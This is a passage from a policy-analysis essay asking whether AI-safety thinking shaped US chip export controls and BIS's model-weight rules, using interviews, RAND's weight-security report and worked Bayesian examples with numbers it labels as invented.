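The details of the chip limits mostly reflect bargaining and mistakes. The Wire China reports that officials debated the new performance limit for months before the October 2023 rule. The Commerce Department proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, but the other three departments and the White House refused. The dispute was over how much American business to give up to slow China down. Safety could have played some part, but nobody in the article says so.

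Buchanan now thinks the first limits were too weak. He told ChinaTalk that if the administration were writing the 2022 rule again, it would target performance density and restrict high-bandwidth memory earlier. This makes it less likely that White House staff wanted the 2022 interconnect condition, which let Nvidia sell the A800, as a compromise, though it may still have been a concession to someone else.

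The thresholds for AI models have a different history. In April 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, published *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*. His first idea was to control exports of the most advanced AI models to every country, perhaps with a threshold for the computing power used in training. His other ideas included licenses for large clusters of chips, security requirements to protect model weights, and tests for dangerous abilities. In January 2025 BIS adopted a worldwide license requirement for exports of model weights, with a threshold based on the computing power used in training.

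The resemblance matters because traditional export controls rarely treat Germany and China as destinations for the same dangerous item. Muehlhauser's reason was also mainly safety, since he wanted to limit the spread of the riskiest models. But BIS could have chosen the same design because it was worried about diversion, and it did not adopt the tests Muehlhauser had suggested.

The rules for storing weights may have come from the same circle. In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which recommended keeping the weights on a small number of tightly controlled systems, making them harder to extract through the interfaces people use, and guarding against insiders. The diffusion rule covered all three, partly with conditions for which BIS cited no existing standard. RAND's researchers and BIS were both worried above all about theft, including by the most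 capable foreign governments. The report may well have influenced the conditions, but if so, a safety-funded institution was mostly helping to shape the response to a conventional security problem.

Estevez defends this part of the rule too, though he told The Wire China that he "wasn't a big fan" of some other parts. He still thinks large buyers of chips should have to meet requirements for cybersecurity, physical access and remote use. He worried, for example, that companies in China would rent chips in the Middle East.

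### How much silence can show

Suppose someone has to judge from a rule's preamble alone whether safety thinking shaped the rule. Before reading it, she thinks there is a 40 percent chance that it did (the numbers here are invented to illustrate the reasoning). If it did, she expects the preamble not to mention safety 80 percent of the time, because the drafters would use reasons that fit the statute. If it did not, she expects no mention 98 percent of the time.

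She reads the preamble and finds nothing about safety. Her new estimate is

(0.40 × 0.80) / (0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.98) = 0.32 / 0.908 ≈ 0.35

The preamble's silence has lowered her estimate by only about 5 percentage points, because she expected it in either case. Her estimate depends far more on where she started. Someone who began at 10 percent would end at 8, and someone who began at 70 would end at 66, so the two would still disagree after reading the preamble.

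The assumption that BIS drafters would leave safety out 80 percent of the time is not extreme. A former Commerce official told The Wire China that Chhabra and his colleagues used the existing law and "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go". People stretching a law that far have good reason to keep to the purposes Congress listed.

Five preambles that don't mention safety are not five separate pieces of evidence if the same lawyers, statute and habits produced them all. Treating them as separate would lower a reader's estimate that safety thinking influenced the controls from 40 percent to about 19. But once she knows that BIS writes this way, the next such preamble gives her very little new evidence.

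Safety language can change the estimate a lot or hardly at all, depending on why officials included it. The table continues the example, starting from the same 40 percent and again using invented numbers.

| What she finds in the preamble | Chance of finding it if safety thinking shaped the rule | Chance if it did not | Her new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence about safety | 80% | 98% | 35% |
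| A safety reason that nobody required | 20% | 2% | 87% |
| Safety words that an executive order required | 90% | 80% | 43% |

The second row applies only if officials had no other motive to mention safety. By late 2023 they sometimes did, because safety had become fashionable and mentioning it could make an ordinary rule look up to date. BIS's reporting proposal of September 2024, with its borrowed language about human control, is closer to the third row. The term "Super Intelligence" in the November 2026 rule should not change the estimate, because BIS had to use it whatever officials believed.

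A rule's design can be better evidence of safety thinking than its language. For example, the rule whose preamble doesn't mention safety might allow sales of large chip clusters, even to Britain or Japan, only if the buyer tests its models for dangerous abilities. That condition would be odd in a rule aimed at China. If she gives it a 15 percent chance of appearing where safety thinking shaped the rule and a 1 percent chance where it did not, finding it would raise her estimate that safety thinking shaped the rule from 35 percent to about 89. Not finding it would lower her estimate only to about 32 percent, because she thought the condition was unlikely even in a rule shaped by safety thinking.

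No chip rule so far contains anything like that condition. The closest is BIS's October 2023 offer to exempt chips that buyers could not combine into very large clusters. That offer should raise the estimate only modestly, because an official who expected only the largest models to matter in a war might have made it too. The training threshold in the diffusion rule should raise the estimate even less, because it is consistent with every motive. The worldwide control on model weights is somewhat stronger evidence, because it was unusual and an employee of a safety funder had publicly proposed something very similar.

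### The records that would be better evidence

Internal records, especially early drafts, could contain evidence that the published reasons lack. If drafts showed that a lawyer removed a paragraph about AI accidents from the October 2022 preamble, that would explain why the final version does not mention them. If no draft had such a paragraph, that would be evidence against safety thinking having influenced the goal of the controls, but only moderate evidence, because experienced officials know what to leave out from the start.

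Memos between the White House and the departments would show how officials argued when they did not have to satisfy a statute. President Biden approved the controls by early 2022, according to The Wire China, and a memo asking him to do so would be the best single document on their goal. Emails would help more with the details and might show, for example, who proposed 10^26 operations or whether someone at BIS consulted RAND's report when writing the conditions on weights.

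Most of these records are not yet available. NSC papers count as presidential records, and the public cannot request the Biden administration's until January 2030, five years after it ended. Biden could also restrict some kinds, including confidential advice, for up to 12 years, until January 2037. The public can already request BIS records under the Freedom of Information Act, but agencies can withhold classified material and internal deliberations, and the 2018 Act protects much of what companies tell BIS when they apply for licenses.

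Public comments on the rules show what companies and safety groups asked for after a rule came out, but not what anyone said to officials beforehand. The White House office that reviews regulations also publishes lists of its meetings with outside groups, though a meeting shows only that a group had access.

For now, interviews are the main substitute. The Wire China spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials for its history of the controls, many of them anonymously. Their accounts largely agree on the main events and on the importance of AI. They are less reliable about motives, because the controls have since become a political fight and nearly everyone who made them has a side.
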